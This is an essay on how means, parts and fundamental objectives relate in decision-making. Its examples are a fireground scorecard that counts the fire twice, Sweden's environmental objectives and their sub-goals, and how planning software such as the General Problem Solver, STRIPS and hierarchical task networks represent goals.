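To sort a list of objectives, Keeney suggests asking of each one why you care about it, what you mean by it, and whether it is part of something more general. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four similar questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. "Why is that important?" leads from a means to its end, and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads back. "What do you mean by that?" leads from a whole to its parts, or from a vague goal to its specifications, and "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads back. Clemen and Reilly put the fundamental objectives in a hierarchy and the means in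 a network, which makes sense because a part usually belongs to one whole, while a means can serve several ends.

Whether a goal is fundamental depends on the decision. A chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book, also called *Value-Focused Thinking*, explains that an end in one decision can be a means in another. For example, a hose crew ordered to put out a kitchen fire can treat putting it out as an end for the next five minutes, while the officer who gave the order treats it as a means.

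### Counting the fire twice

Suppose the crew at Rosa's house is too small to fight the fire while searching for her and her son. In Plan A the crew searches first, and in Plan B it puts water on the fire before searching. The figures below are invented. A score of 1 means the plan would fully achieve the goal, and the scores for lives are the estimated chances that Rosa and her son survive.

| Goal | Weight | Plan A: search first | Plan B: water first |
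|---|---|---|---|
| Saving lives | 6 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Stopping the fire | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Saving property | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total for all three | | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Total without stopping the fire | | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The officer multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. With all three goals on the scorecard, Plan B wins easily. But if stopping the fire matters here only as a means to saving lives and property, the officer has counted its benefits twice, and Plan A wins once the row for stopping the fire is removed. The 0.55 for lives is the officer's estimate of what will happen to Rosa and her son if the crew starts with the fire, so it already includes whatever good the water does them. The 0.6 for property already includes what the water does for the living room.

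Plan A's lead of 0.1 is too small to rely on, but including the fire on the scorecard distorts the choice considerably. Plan A wins without the fire if lives have a weight above 5, but with the fire included, they need a weight above 23. An officer who thinks these two lives matter six times as much as the house would therefore, with the fire included, choose as if they mattered much less.

If putting out the fire is part of success in its own right, it deserves some weight. The crew at Rosa's house now need to settle whether it is a part or a means, because any weight above one sixth makes Plan B the better choice. They did not need to settle this earlier because they would have done the same things on either view. The weight should cover only what putting out the fire is worth apart from its effects on lives and property. The example of the paper burning harmlessly in a metal bin suggests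 that this is very little.

The total on Keeney's kind of scorecard records how far the crew has achieved the parts. It is not a further result of Rosa's survival, so saving lives is not just a means to a high total. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter in the Adrian Piper Research Archive, describes classical utility theory as treating every particular end roughly as a means, which people pursue only because it results in happiness, pleasure or satisfied desires.

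Means are still useful for finding plans and tracking progress. Keeney recommends asking how one could do better on each means as well as on each fundamental objective, because the answers suggest new plans. An officer who asks how to slow the fire might think of sending someone to shut the kitchen door. Means are also easier to observe. Krautwurm and Wichardt (2025), in *Preferences, goals and implications for paternalism*, argue that people guide their choices by instrumental goals because they cannot work out how each action affects their terminal goals, the fundamental things they want from life. Someone who wants a long and healthy life aims to eat more vegetables, and accepts that this will sometimes lead to a worse choice. Similarly, an officer can see within a minute whether water is reaching the fire, but cannot see Rosa's chance of survival. It is therefore useful to monitor progress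 in stopping the fire, even when stopping it should earn no points.

Leaving a fundamental objective off the list is just as serious. Keeney reports that people typically write down only about half of the values relevant to an important decision, and that the ones they miss matter as much to them as the ones they list. At Basel, a scorecard that left out the river would have made the firefighters' use of water look like a success.

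### What matters most and what to do first

Rescue need not always come first, even when lives are given the most weight. The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA, 2024) explains in a draft chapter on search and rescue that firefighters can help a trapped person either by moving the person away from the hazard or by removing the hazard.

NFPA based the chapter on 21 experiments by the Fire Safety Research Institute (FSRI), whose researchers set fires in two identical furnished single-storey houses and measured heat and toxic gas. FSRI's *Timing of Suppression and Search* (2023) advises crews to search the house and attack the fire at the same time if they have enough people. Water applied effectively, from inside or outside, reduces the heat and toxic gas that threaten trapped occupants. FSRI's *Analysis of Search and Rescue Tactics in Single-Story Single-Family Homes Part II* reports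 that water slowed the rise in occupants' exposure to heat in kitchen and living-room fires. FSRI's *New Report on Search & Rescue Tactics in Single‑Story Homes* (2026) describes ten further experiments, in which a well-aimed stream from outside rapidly improved conditions inside. But conditions in unventilated rooms far from the fire could keep getting worse even after crews had controlled it.

NFPA says a crew that has found someone should consider waiting to bring them out if a closed door protects the room from the fire and the only way out leads past the flames. It may be safer to move the person after water has made the route less dangerous. A crew that waits for this reason is still putting the occupant's life first.

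Findings like these belong in the scores for lives and property. If the officer concluded from them that water first would give Rosa and her son a 0.70 chance, Plan B would win by 4.8 to 4.0 without any points for stopping the fire. Giving points for stopping the fire would favour water even at fires where it helped nobody. The experiments do not settle what to do at Rosa's house, though, because they measured conditions in single-storey houses, and FSRI's main advice is for crews large enough to do both jobs at once.

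Now suppose that Rosa and her son meet the crew on the lawn, and the crew is certain that nobody else is inside. The crew no longer has any reason to search, because searching was a means to making people safe and they are already safe. Stopping the fire now matters only for the sake of the house, the neighbours and the crew's own safety. Saving the living room is as important as it was before, but the choice between the plans now depends on it, because the score for lives is 1 under both.

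Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, describe an officer who reasoned this way. At an ordinary house fire, he sent a hose crew inside to drive the flames out. Spraying through the back windows might have been quicker, but it would have pushed the fire further into the house. When the interviewers asked about that option, he said it might be right if nobody was inside, if the house was not worth saving, or if an attack from inside would endanger the buildings next door.

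### Whether life always comes first

A weight of 6 for two lives against 1 for a house is surely too low, and some people would say that no number is high enough. They want a lexical ranking, in which no gain on a lower goal can make up for any loss on a higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, where any word that starts with A comes before any word that starts with B, whatever letters follow. Under a lexical ranking with life at the top, Plan A would rank first even if it raised the chance of survival only from 0.550 to 0.551 while Plan B saved every house on the street.

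That may be tolerable when only Rosa's and her son's lives are at stake. But life safety also covers firefighters, and going into a burning building always puts them at some risk. If the house is empty, going in would risk lives without saving any, so the crew could never do it to save property. They probably could not even drive to the fire, since firefighters sometimes die in road accidents. Leaving crew lives out of the top rank would be worse, because firefighters would then have to accept any danger for the slightest improvement in an occupant's chances.

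The fire services avoid both results by matching the risk to what a crew can save. The International Association of Fire Chiefs (IAFC) gives three rules in its *Rules of Engagement for Firefighter Survival*. Firefighters should take no risk for lives or property they cannot save, limited risk for property they can save, and "vigilant and measured" risk for lives they can save. The IAFC also describes these levels more informally as risking nothing, a little or a lot. Fire Engineering's *Risk Management on the Fireground* reports that the New York fire department tells its members that risk must be in proportion to "the expected gain".

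These rules depend on both what the crew can change and how much it matters. Someone who could not survive is no less valuable than someone who could, but nothing the crew does would be a means to saving them. The IAFC therefore advises crews not to search areas where no one could survive until the fire is under control. Officers can misjudge whether someone could survive. NFPA says that a closed door drastically improves a trapped person's chances, so an officer who judges by the smoke at the front of a house might give up too soon on someone behind a closed door in a back bedroom.

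The IAFC has also used language that sounds lexical, stating in its *Rules of Engagement for Incident Commanders* that "no building is worth the life of a firefighter". Yet in the same series, the IAFC allows crews to take some risk, up to a strict limit, for a building they can save. Suppose, to invent another figure, that each entry into an empty but savable building carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that a firefighter will die. If crews make 100,000 such entries, about one firefighter will probably die for the sake of property, even though nobody chose a building over a life.

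I think that policy can still be reasonable. People accept similar risks for much smaller benefits, such as when they drive to the shops. But the policy weighs small risks against property and rules out large ones, so it is not a lexical ranking. Officers have to decide where to draw the line, and watch that the risks from a series of jobs, each just below it, do not add up to a total well above it.

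The British "firefighter safety maxim" also allows more risk where the potential benefit is greater. According to the National Operational Guidance Programme's *The Foundation for Incident Command* (2024, now archived), crews should do high-risk work only if it might save someone's life or stop the incident from escalating quickly and seriously. Escalation is bad mainly because of the harm it would cause, so the maxim lists a means, preventing escalation, alongside an end, saving life. This is harmless as long as commanders ask what the escalation threatens. A commander who took high risks to stop a fire spreading through a row of derelict sheds, with nothing else nearby, would repeat the mistake in the scorecard.

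Weights avoid the absurd results of a lexical ranking, but people have to choose them carefully. They can't get a weight just from the statement that life matters more than property. Keeney says that setting priorities means comparing specified amounts, and asks whether it is worth $30 million to cut the annual chance that an offshore platform fails from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the platform will run for 30 years, a company that would pay this values preventing a failure at about $1 billion or more. Similarly, the weight for property at Rosa's house should be lower if the only thing left to save is a garden shed.

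### When adding up the parts goes wrong

A weighted total also assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Moore denied this in *Principia Ethica*, where he also attacked Mill's use of the word "part". His example is a person's awareness of something beautiful. He thought this whole was very valuable, although awareness by itself had little value, and so did a beautiful thing that nobody was aware of. He called such wholes organic.

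Moore also used these wholes to explain how parts differ from means. A means is necessary only because of the laws of nature, so if those laws were different, the same good might exist without it. But a whole needs every one of its parts to exist, whatever the laws of nature are.

Suppose a burning archive holds the only copy of an unpublished string quartet, in four booklets, one for each player. A salvage crew can save three booklets for certain, or it can try a route that gives a 60% chance of saving all four and a 40% chance of saving none. If each booklet is worth one point, the safe plan scores 3 and the risky plan scores 2.4 on average. But if the goal is to have a quartet that people can play, three booklets achieve almost nothing, and the crew should try for all four.

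Different weights would not fix this. For the risky plan to win whichever booklet the safe plan left behind, each booklet would need more than 40% of the total weight, which is impossible with four booklets. The mistake is adding up the booklets, which treats the archive's f, in the notation from the concert example, as an average when it is close to a minimum.

The simplest remedy is to score the complete quartet as one item. The decision analysts Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out when it is legitimate to add the scores of separate parts. Roughly, each part has to be worth the same whatever happens to the others. That is nearly true of Rosa's house, since her survival is worth no less if the living room burns, although a saved living room matters less if nobody survives to use it.

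### How commanders decide

Officers at a fire usually recognise a familiar type of situation and do what normally works in it, rather than adding up weights. Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 32 incidents, most of them difficult or unusual. The officers relied on recognition at 127 (81%) of the 156 decision points, moments when they could have done something else. They compared options with each other at fewer than 12% of these points, and made nearly four fifths of their decisions in under a minute. Swartwood draws on this "recognition-primed" model in his account of expert intuition.

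When officers doubted their first idea, they often imagined carrying it out. One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the supports of a sign on a motorway bridge. He thought of the standard harness, but turning her over to fasten it would have endangered her and his crew, and fastening it from behind would have strained her back. He rejected a second kind of strap for the same reasons, could not find a simple way to adapt it, and then thought of the belt that firefighters use on ladders. This took less than a minute. At no point did he weigh one piece of equipment against another. The woman's safety and the crew's safety were tests that each idea had to pass. (The belt turned out to be too big for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of firefighters below.)

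Klein and colleagues considered whether officers choose lexically, comparing options on the most important point and using the next one only to break ties. They rejected this description because most officers were not comparing options at all. Their finding is evidence about how officers think, but it doesn't show whether lexical rankings or weighted totals give the right answers.

Another of their cases shows how an officer's focus can change while the ranking stays the same. The officer found a fire in the laundry chute of a block of flats and sent a hose crew to the second floor to cut it off. Then he saw smoke coming from under the roof and realised that the fire had spread along the top floor. Klein and colleagues say that his dominant goal shifted from putting out the fire to search and rescue. But he may have put the residents first throughout. Stopping the fire was the best way to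 protect them until he could no longer contain it, and then the best way was to get them out.

The study relied on the memories of officers, who rarely remembered choosing. The researchers often had to supply the alternatives, sometimes by asking what a foolish novice might have done. They also had no formal check on whether different coders would classify a decision the same way. The 81% figure is therefore rough, but high enough that moderate errors would not change the overall conclusion.

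In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes* (2015), Cohen-Hatton and Honey tried to get British commanders to plan more explicitly. An earlier study with helmet cameras had found that commanders tended to go straight from assessing a situation to acting. Cohen-Hatton and Honey randomly assigned commanders to an hour of either standard or goal-oriented training. The goal-oriented training taught them to ask, before acting, why they were doing it, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits were worth the risks.

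The commanders then dealt with simulated incidents. Two experiments used a house fire, a road accident and a fire in a skip, first in virtual reality and then on a training ground. The last experiment used only the house fire, in a building that the researchers set alight. The table gives the average number of times that commanders mentioned goals, and benefits or risks.

| Setting | Commanders | Goals: goal-oriented training | Goals: standard training | Benefits or risks: goal-oriented training | Benefits or risks: standard training |
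|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 46 | 16.3 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Training ground | 10 | 24.4 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Real fire | 24 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

In all three settings, commanders with standard training moved from assessment to action more often than to planning. Goal-oriented training reversed this tendency in virtual reality and removed it in the other two settings without clearly reversing it. The commanders who planned more were not significantly slower to respond to unexpected events.

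"Why am I doing this?" is nearly the same as Keeney's question about why you care about a value, and it is a good way to spot a means. An officer who answers "to protect the people upstairs" has a reason not to score the fire separately. The question doesn't help the officer judge how much each end matters. The question about benefits and risks comes closer, but the training had less effect there, and the difference in how often commanders mentioned benefits and risks was statistically significant only at the real fire.

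Two goals conflicted in one event in the virtual house fire. The temperature rose sharply, endangering the firefighters, while someone still needed rescuing. Cohen-Hatton and Honey report how quickly commanders responded to such events, but not which goal they put first. They also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the training led to better decisions. Even so, Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the emergency services* says that their research led to changes in national guidance and training.

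If experienced officers mostly act on recognition, any ranking has to influence them beforehand, through the rules they learn, the drills they practise and the reviews they hold after a fire. Their own experience may not be enough to correct a bad ranking. An officer can always see whether the fire went out, but will seldom find out whether a different plan would have saved someone. Over a career, officers could therefore learn to give putting out the fire more weight than they would on reflection. This is a guess that neither study was designed to test.

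## Sweden's environmental objectives: sub-goals that give a vague goal its content

A fire officer can see whether a fire is out. It is harder to see whether a country has good towns and buildings, yet the Swedish parliament made that a national goal in April 1999. A Good Built Environment was one of fifteen environmental quality objectives it adopted, along with others such as Clean Air and Sustainable Forests. Over the next three years parliament added 69 more definite sub-goals, known as interim targets. The Swedish Environmental Objectives Council's *Sweden's Environmental Objectives* (2003) lists eight for the built environment, including these:

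- By 2010, 5% fewer people than in 1998 should live with traffic noise above the official guide values.
- By 2010, Sweden should extract no more than 12 million tonnes of natural gravel a year.
- By 2010, at least a quarter of the built environments with cultural heritage value should have long-term protection.
- By 2020, every home should have less than 200 becquerels per cubic metre of radon, a radioactive gas linked to lung cancer.

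Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, says that the sub-goals of a vague goal both help people achieve it and give it meaning, so their relationship to it is "not merely instrumental but also constitutive". As an example of sub-goals that fall short, she reports that those of A Good Built Environment left out security and accessibility, which most people expect of a good built environment. It isn't obvious how both points can be true, because if the sub-goals define the objective, there seems to be nothing for them to leave out.

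### Four relations between goals

Edvardsson Björnberg starts from the idea that people set goals because they expect this to help them get what they want. A goal does that best when it is precise, when people can tell how close they are to it, when they can achieve or at least approach it, and when it motivates them. These qualities can conflict, because a precise goal may inspire nobody and an inspiring one may give little guidance. One solution is to set an inspiring goal and put precise sub-goals under it. How well such a system works depends partly on four relations between the goals in it:

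- **Operationalisation:** a sub-goal gives information about what would realise the higher-order goal, or about how to pursue it.
- **Means and ends:** people adopt a sub-goal in order to contribute to the higher-order goal, because they believe it will help to cause it.
- **Support:** achieving one goal makes it easier to achieve another, whatever people's reasons for adopting it.
- **Conflict:** achieving one goal makes it harder or impossible to achieve another.

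Every means supports its end, but a goal can support another without being a means to it. In Edvardsson Björnberg's example, a government wants to protect wildlife in the North Sea and decides to draw up action programmes for endangered species. The programmes turn out to require marine biologists, so they also serve the goal of reducing unemployment among professionals. They are not a means to that goal, because the government did not adopt them to create jobs.

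Edvardsson Björnberg's clearest case of conflict is also Swedish. The food agency wanted to lower the temperature in rooms where people handled food from 8°C to 4°C for hygiene, while the work environment agency wanted to raise it to 12°C for the workers' sake. Most conflicts are milder and come from a shortage of money or time. She doesn't think having conflicting goals is always irrational, since people could rule out conflict only by avoiding goals that commit them to anything.

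Operationalising a goal can mean setting sub-goals that are part of it or sub-goals that are means to it. The United Nations made its goal of improving maternal health more definite by aiming to cut the maternal mortality ratio by three quarters, and fewer maternal deaths are part of better maternal health. A goal of gender equality in working life had the sub-goal that every firm with more than ten employees should have an equality plan by 2010. Such a plan is only a means, since a firm could write one and still pay women less. Edvardsson Björnberg says that both sub-goals "specify" the goal above them, a much wider use of the word than Richardson's.

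None of the four relations is simply that of a part to a whole. The closest is what she calls logical support, which holds between the goals of staying a bachelor all year and not marrying until next year. She thinks people rarely hold two goals connected in this way, because there would be little point. But people who aim at a whole usually aim at its parts too. For example, a string quartet cannot give its concert without playing the cello part, and the players intend to do both.

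### Five requirements for sub-goals

A sub-goal can fit the definition of operationalisation and still not help, so Edvardsson Björnberg sets five requirements for good sub-goals. The simplest is that they should be useful. For example, Sarah wants to bathe in a Scottish burn, or stream, at least once in her life, and adopts the sub-goal of getting to one. This doesn't help her, because she already knew she had to go to a burn to bathe in it. Choosing a particular burn and a week in August would be more useful.

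Sub-goals should also be relevant to the goal above them. Edvardsson Björnberg imagines a police force that wants to solve more violent crimes. It adopts the sub-goal of solving a higher percentage of sex crimes and, to achieve that, a further sub-goal of removing from its list any sex crime not solved within three weeks. Suppose there are 100 cases, of which the police solve 30 in the first three weeks and would solve another 10 if they kept working. Continuing would give them a 40% success rate. Removing the 70 unsolved cases raises the rate to 100%, because only the 30 solved cases remain on the list, but the police solve 10 fewer crimes.

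Each of these sub-goals seems reasonable when compared with the goal directly above it. Solving sex crimes is part of solving violent crimes, and striking off unsolved cases does raise the percentage. But the percentage is only evidence of how well the police are solving crimes, and they can raise it without solving any. Police chiefs should therefore check every sub-goal against the top goal as well as the one directly above it.

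Consistency requires that sub-goals not require incompatible actions. This is right for sub-goals that are rival ways of achieving a goal, but too strict for those that are parts of it. Parts can compete without any of them being a mistake, as saving lives and saving property can at a fire. For example, the Swedish Environmental Objectives Council counted the switch away from fossil fuels for heating as progress towards A Good Built Environment, but warned that burning wood in small boilers could harm the local environment. A town that wants both less fossil fuel use and cleaner air has to weigh the two goals against each other, but it need not drop either.

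Sub-goals are comprehensive if they cover the most important aspects of the goal, or what people regularly mean by it. The sub-goals of A Good Built Environment were not comprehensive. They dealt with matters such as noise, gravel, waste, heritage and indoor air, so a town could have met them all even if people were afraid to walk home at night and wheelchair users could not get into the library.

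Adding sub-goals is the obvious remedy, but Edvardsson Björnberg warns that after a certain point a longer list makes the system harder to use. Her last requirement, non-redundancy, helps keep the list short by ruling out two sub-goals for the same aspect of a goal. Overlap is a bigger problem if officials use the list as a scorecard, because they will count some things twice.

### The objective in 2026

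Sweden now has sixteen objectives and has changed how it divides them up. According to Sveriges miljömål's *The environmental objectives system*, each objective has "specifications" that clarify the state of the environment to be attained, while separate "milestone targets" set out the changes in society needed to reach it. This roughly matches the distinction between constitutive sub-goals and means. However, one specification of A Good Built Environment is that towns are planned from a coherent and sustainable perspective, and good planning is surely a means to a good town rather than part of what makes it good to live in.

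The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's annual review of progress, *Årlig uppföljning av Sveriges nationella miljömål 2026* (Naturvårdsverket, 2026), lists ten specifications for the built environment that partly fill the two gaps. Paths for walking and cycling should be safe, public transport and nearby green spaces should be accessible, and people should not face unacceptable risks to their health or safety. But none of the ten mentions crime, and access to buildings is covered only by a general requirement that the built environment should support people's needs. That requirement is part of a specification called "a good everyday environment", which also includes beauty and comfort. This specification is almost as vague as the objective itself, and the agency lists no measures aimed specifically at it in 2025.

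Naturvårdsverket found no clear trend in the built environment. In 2023, 86.3% of new homes were within 400 metres of a public transport stop, up from 85% the year before, but urban green space in 151 municipalities shrank by just over 3,000 hectares between 2018 and 2023. Across all sixteen objectives, the agency judged that the environment was improving for two and getting worse for five, with no clear trend for nine. Seven milestone targets were due for a final assessment, and the agency did not find that Sweden had met any of them. Its last assessment of whether Sweden would achieve the objectives themselves was in 2023, and it planned the next for autumn 2026.

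### How sub-goals can give meaning and still leave things out

Sub-goals might give a vague goal meaning by defining it, providing evidence of it or making it more precise. Whether they can leave anything out depends on which of these they do.

If the eight interim targets defined a good built environment, security could not have been missing from them, because any town that met the targets would have a good built environment, however dangerous its streets were. Any list of sub-goals would also automatically meet two of Edvardsson Björnberg's requirements, since the list would be comprehensive and each sub-goal would be relevant to the goal it helped to define. The police could define "solving more violent crimes" as raising the percentage solved, and striking cases off the list would then count as solving crimes.

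The Swedish Environmental Objectives Council did not treat its targets as definitions, though governments do sometimes define terms like this, as when a tax law lays down what counts as a small business. If the targets were definitions, someone could reply that the complaint about security was a complaint that Sweden had chosen the wrong goal. But the council wrote that an objective is "more than simply the sum" of its interim targets, and gave Clean Air as an example. Sweden was on course to meet all four Clean Air targets, yet the council thought the objective needed further action, because there was no target for the fine particles that might be causing about 200 deaths a year in Stockholm. That judgement would have been a contradiction if the targets had defined clean air.

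The council's other examples differ from Clean Air. Sweden could have met all its targets for Zero Eutrophication, which aims to stop excess nutrients from polluting water, and still have missed the objective, because many of the nutrients came from other countries and phosphorus already in the mud of lakes and seas would keep leaking out for a very long time. These targets left out some of the causes of clean water, whereas the Clean Air targets left out part of what clean air consists of. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency was to propose a target for particles that same year to fill the gap in Clean Air, but no new Swedish target would stop nutrients from arriving from abroad.

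If sub-goals only provide evidence for a goal, that explains how they can leave parts of it out, but they no longer constitute it. A survey in which people say they feel safe is not part of their safety, just as a thermometer reading is not part of a patient's health. A recent Swedish proposal shows how much the evidence for a goal can differ from its content. In 2025 the government set a separate goal for urban development, that towns should be lively, safe and robust places where people want to spend time. Rådet för levande städer, a council of eleven public agencies, proposed six sub-goals in *Förslag till delmål och indikatorer för det nationella målet för stadsutveckling* (2026). One is that people should find towns safe and accessible at any hour.

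Rådet för levande städer can track safety with annual surveys that ask whether people feel unsafe outdoors late in the evening. But it found no systematic monitoring of whether parks, squares, buildings and public transport are accessible to everyone, and it concluded that existing indicators cannot cover the whole goal. It still kept accessibility in the sub-goal, which was right because steps keep wheelchair users out whether or not anyone collects statistics on accessibility.

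The remaining possibility is that a goal has some content before anyone gives it sub-goals, and the sub-goals make it more precise. Anyone who wants good homes wants homes that don't give people lung cancer, but you can't tell from the words "a good built environment" whether the limit for radon should be 200 becquerels or 150. Parliament had to choose a limit, and once it chose 200, it could say that a home with 250 fell short. In the notation from the quartet example, the vague goal roughly determines which c's there are, and a sub-goal defines what counts as fully achieving one of them. The sub-goals can therefore give the goal some of its content and still leave out security, if nobody has yet said how much security is enough.

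Of the three readings, only this one fits both of Edvardsson Björnberg's points. It also explains why the vague goal is worth keeping once it has sub-goals. A goal defined by its list of sub-goals would be useful only as a slogan, but people can use a goal with content of its own to judge when the list needs changing.

But the reading supports a weaker claim than hers, because a sub-goal can tell people something about a goal without being part of it. If a town says it will improve the built environment by paying wardens to patrol at night, residents learn that it has safety in mind, but the wardens are still only a means to safety. A precise target can also leave open what achieving the goal would be. More than two million Swedes lived with traffic noise above the guide values outside their homes, and meeting the target of a 5% cut by 2010 would have left about 1.9 million of them in that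 position. The target only sets how much of the problem to deal with by then, while the guide values define what counts as quiet enough.

### Whose meaning counts

It is less clear where a vague goal gets its content before it has sub-goals. Edvardsson Björnberg mentions both the important aspects of the goal and what people regularly mean by it, and these can differ. Few people who talk about a good built environment have gravel in mind, so if the content is what people regularly mean, the interim targets wrongly included gravel as well as leaving other things out. But the objective's official wording asks for good long-term management of land, water and other resources, which plausibly includes gravel.

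Ordinary usage is also an imperfect standard. Most people can climb stairs, so they may forget accessibility when they describe a good town, but they would probably agree that it belonged on the list if someone pointed it out. This suggests asking what people would accept on reflection, which is the standard Richardson used for specifications. That standard leaves a lot to judgement here too.

In *Problem structuring*, Eden and Ackermann suggest a more practical way to find out what an organisation is aiming at, based on their work with more than 250 organisations. They look at the problems managers choose to work on, and advise against taking published goals too seriously. A school, for example, would not normally list controlling drug use among its aims, but might add it once it had a drug problem.

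A town might add security to its goals in the same way, after a series of attacks in a park. It would be natural to say that security had been part of a good built environment all along, just as a living river was already part of what people in Basel wanted. It is less clear that saving gravel was already part of the goal. Someone who had never thought about where concrete comes from could learn all the facts and still say that saving gravel was a worthwhile goal of a different kind. Parliament would then be adding to the goal's ordinary meaning by including gravel, rather than making that meaning more precise.

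### Sub-goals in management research

Researchers who study organisations often treat sub-goals purely as means. *Goal Hierarchies* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Management Studies*, examines how organisations respond to feedback on their performance on several goals at once. Most earlier research considered goals with no clear ranking, whereas this article considers hierarchies in which the sub-goals are "temporally prior and instrumental", meaning that organisations reach them earlier and use them to achieve a primary goal. Its main finding is that organisations' responses to the two levels depend on each other, and that organisations handle multiple goals in a more sophisticated way than earlier work suggested.

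This is compatible with Edvardsson Björnberg's claim, because she accepts that when an end is clear, people can fix it first and then look for means. A company that wants to make a profit knows fairly well what would count as making one. She thinks goals are seldom so clear, and public goals like Sweden's aren't.

But *Goal Hierarchies* combines two features that don't always occur together. A sub-goal can be achieved before the higher-order goal and still be part of it, as the first movement of a quartet is part of the performance. Sweden's radon target was an example, because every home that met it was already a better home, whatever happened to the rest of the objective.

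The difference affects how an organisation should respond when it misses a sub-goal. Suppose a hotel chain tries to fill its rooms in order to make a profit, and makes a large profit with half of them empty. It has no reason to regret the empty rooms unless filling them would have brought in more. By contrast, good results on noise and waste could not make up for missing Sweden's radon target, because they would not help the people living in houses above the radon limit. In 2003 the Swedish Environmental Objectives Council estimated that there were about 280,000 such houses and that owners were fixing about 1,000 a year, a rate at which the work would take 280 years. Officials might have stopped worrying about the radon target if they had seen it only as a means to a good overall result. A hotel manager who saw full rooms as part of success might make the opposite mistake and keep cutting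 prices until the chain lost money.

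## A round trip: how planning software breaks up goals

Sweden adopted A Good Built Environment as a goal before anyone had settled everything it included. Planning software cannot start from a goal that vague. Someone first has to write the goal in a form the program can compare with a description of the world or match against stored instructions. Programmers have used several such forms since the 1950s, and the choice of form affects whether the program can represent the parts of a goal as well as the means to it.

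One of the earliest planning programs was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed with J. C. Shaw in the late 1950s. It used a method they called means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the present state with the goal state and find a difference.
2. Pick an action that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the action is not yet possible, make its preconditions a sub-goal and go back to step 1 with that sub-goal.
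4. Carry out the action, and repeat until no difference remains.

In Newell and Simon's everyday example, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school. Driving would get them there, but the car needs a new battery. Getting a battery becomes a sub-goal, and so does telling the repair shop to bring one. Both sub-goals are means to the trip rather than parts of it, since neither takes the child any of the way to school.

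The program mostly solved problems in logic. In the last steps of a run reproduced in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, it has to turn "(P or Q) and R" into "(Q or P) and R". The two differ only in the order of P and Q, so it picks a rule for swapping two terms, checks that the rule's condition fits, and applies it. Earlier in the run, it rejects a sub-goal as "No easier than Goal 6", a goal it had already set.

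Later planners also turned preconditions into sub-goals. The best known, STRIPS (1971), describes each action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. A plan is any series of possible actions that ends in a state where the goal's conditions hold. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) say that goals in classical planning are typically predicates on states of affairs, meaning descriptions that a state either fits or does not.

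### A goal that is already true

Suppose Mina, who lives in Washington, wants to make a round trip to Las Vegas. A programmer might write the goal state as "Mina is in Washington", because the trip will end there. But she is already in Washington, so means-ends analysis finds no difference to reduce, and the shortest plan is to stay at home.

A description of the final state leaves out how people get there, which is sometimes part of what they want. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, illustrate this with a round trip to New York. They also contrast building a house with having one, since someone who buys a house has one without having built it.

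The programmer could add a fact, "Mina has been to Las Vegas", which is false at the start and must be true at the end. The planner would then send her there, but it would treat this fact as one more effect of travelling, like the car's new location. Driving causes Mina to arrive in Las Vegas, but her being there constitutes her having been there rather than causing it. The planner can work without that distinction, but the programmer has to invent a new fact for everything that matters about the journey, such as seeing a show before dinner.

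Another solution is to state goals about a whole course of events, such as being in Las Vegas at some time and in Washington later. Abel and Ho mention operators for time as one way to make classical planning goals richer.

### The trip as a network of tasks

Hierarchical task networks start from things to do. A primitive task is an action the agent can carry out directly, while a compound task, such as making a trip, is carried out through subtasks. There are also goal tasks, which work like the goals in STRIPS. A method gives one way to carry out a task by listing subtasks, with constraints on their order and on what must be true before or after them. The planner keeps replacing tasks with the subtasks from a suitable method until only primitive tasks remain, and then looks for an order that satisfies every constraint.

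Erol and colleagues give a small network for a trip from Washington to Las Vegas. The traveller goes there, sees a show and gets rich in either order, and goes home. Their simplified method for going anywhere is to rent a car and then drive. Using it for both journeys gives this plan:

1. Rent a car.
2. Drive from Washington to Las Vegas.
3. See a show and get rich, in either order.
4. Rent a car.
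5. Drive from Las Vegas to Washington.

If we simplify by treating getting rich as a primitive task, the network allows two plans. If Mina wants to get rich before the show, adding that order as a constraint leaves only one. Staying at home is not a plan for this network, because it carries out none of the tasks.

Constraints can also exclude unwanted means. If a traveller has no driving licence, a STRIPS-style planner might include driving lessons in the plan. A method can instead include the constraint that the traveller already has a licence, so the planner has to find another way to travel.

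### Expressive power and decidability

Erol and colleagues proved that task networks are strictly more expressive than STRIPS-style problems, and not just an "efficiency hack" for giving a STRIPS-style planner useful hints, as some researchers had thought. Any STRIPS-style problem can be rewritten as a task network with the same successful plans, but some task networks have sets of successful plans that no STRIPS-style problem has.

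This is because a STRIPS-style problem has only a finite number of states, so a machine with a fixed amount of memory could check its plans by reading them from start to finish. Task networks can describe plans that such a machine could not check. For example, "walk out and back" could have two methods. One is to take a step out and a step back. The other is to take a step out, carry out "walk out and back", and take a step back. The resulting plans have any number of steps out followed by the same number back, and a machine with fixed memory could not keep track of the number of steps on a long enough walk.

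This power makes it harder to find out whether a plan exists. If a STRIPS-style plan passes through the same state twice, the planner can cut out everything in between, so it has only finitely many plans to check. With task networks the planner cannot do this, because the task may require the loop, as in a round trip. Erol and colleagues proved that the problem is only semi-decidable, meaning that a program can eventually find a plan if there is one, but no program can always tell when there is none. This holds even if each method lists at most two subtasks in a fixed order.

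Their proof turns two grammars into two tasks whose steps must alternate, with each symbol from one task matched by the same symbol from the other. A plan exists only if the grammars can produce a common string, and no program can decide that for every pair of grammars.

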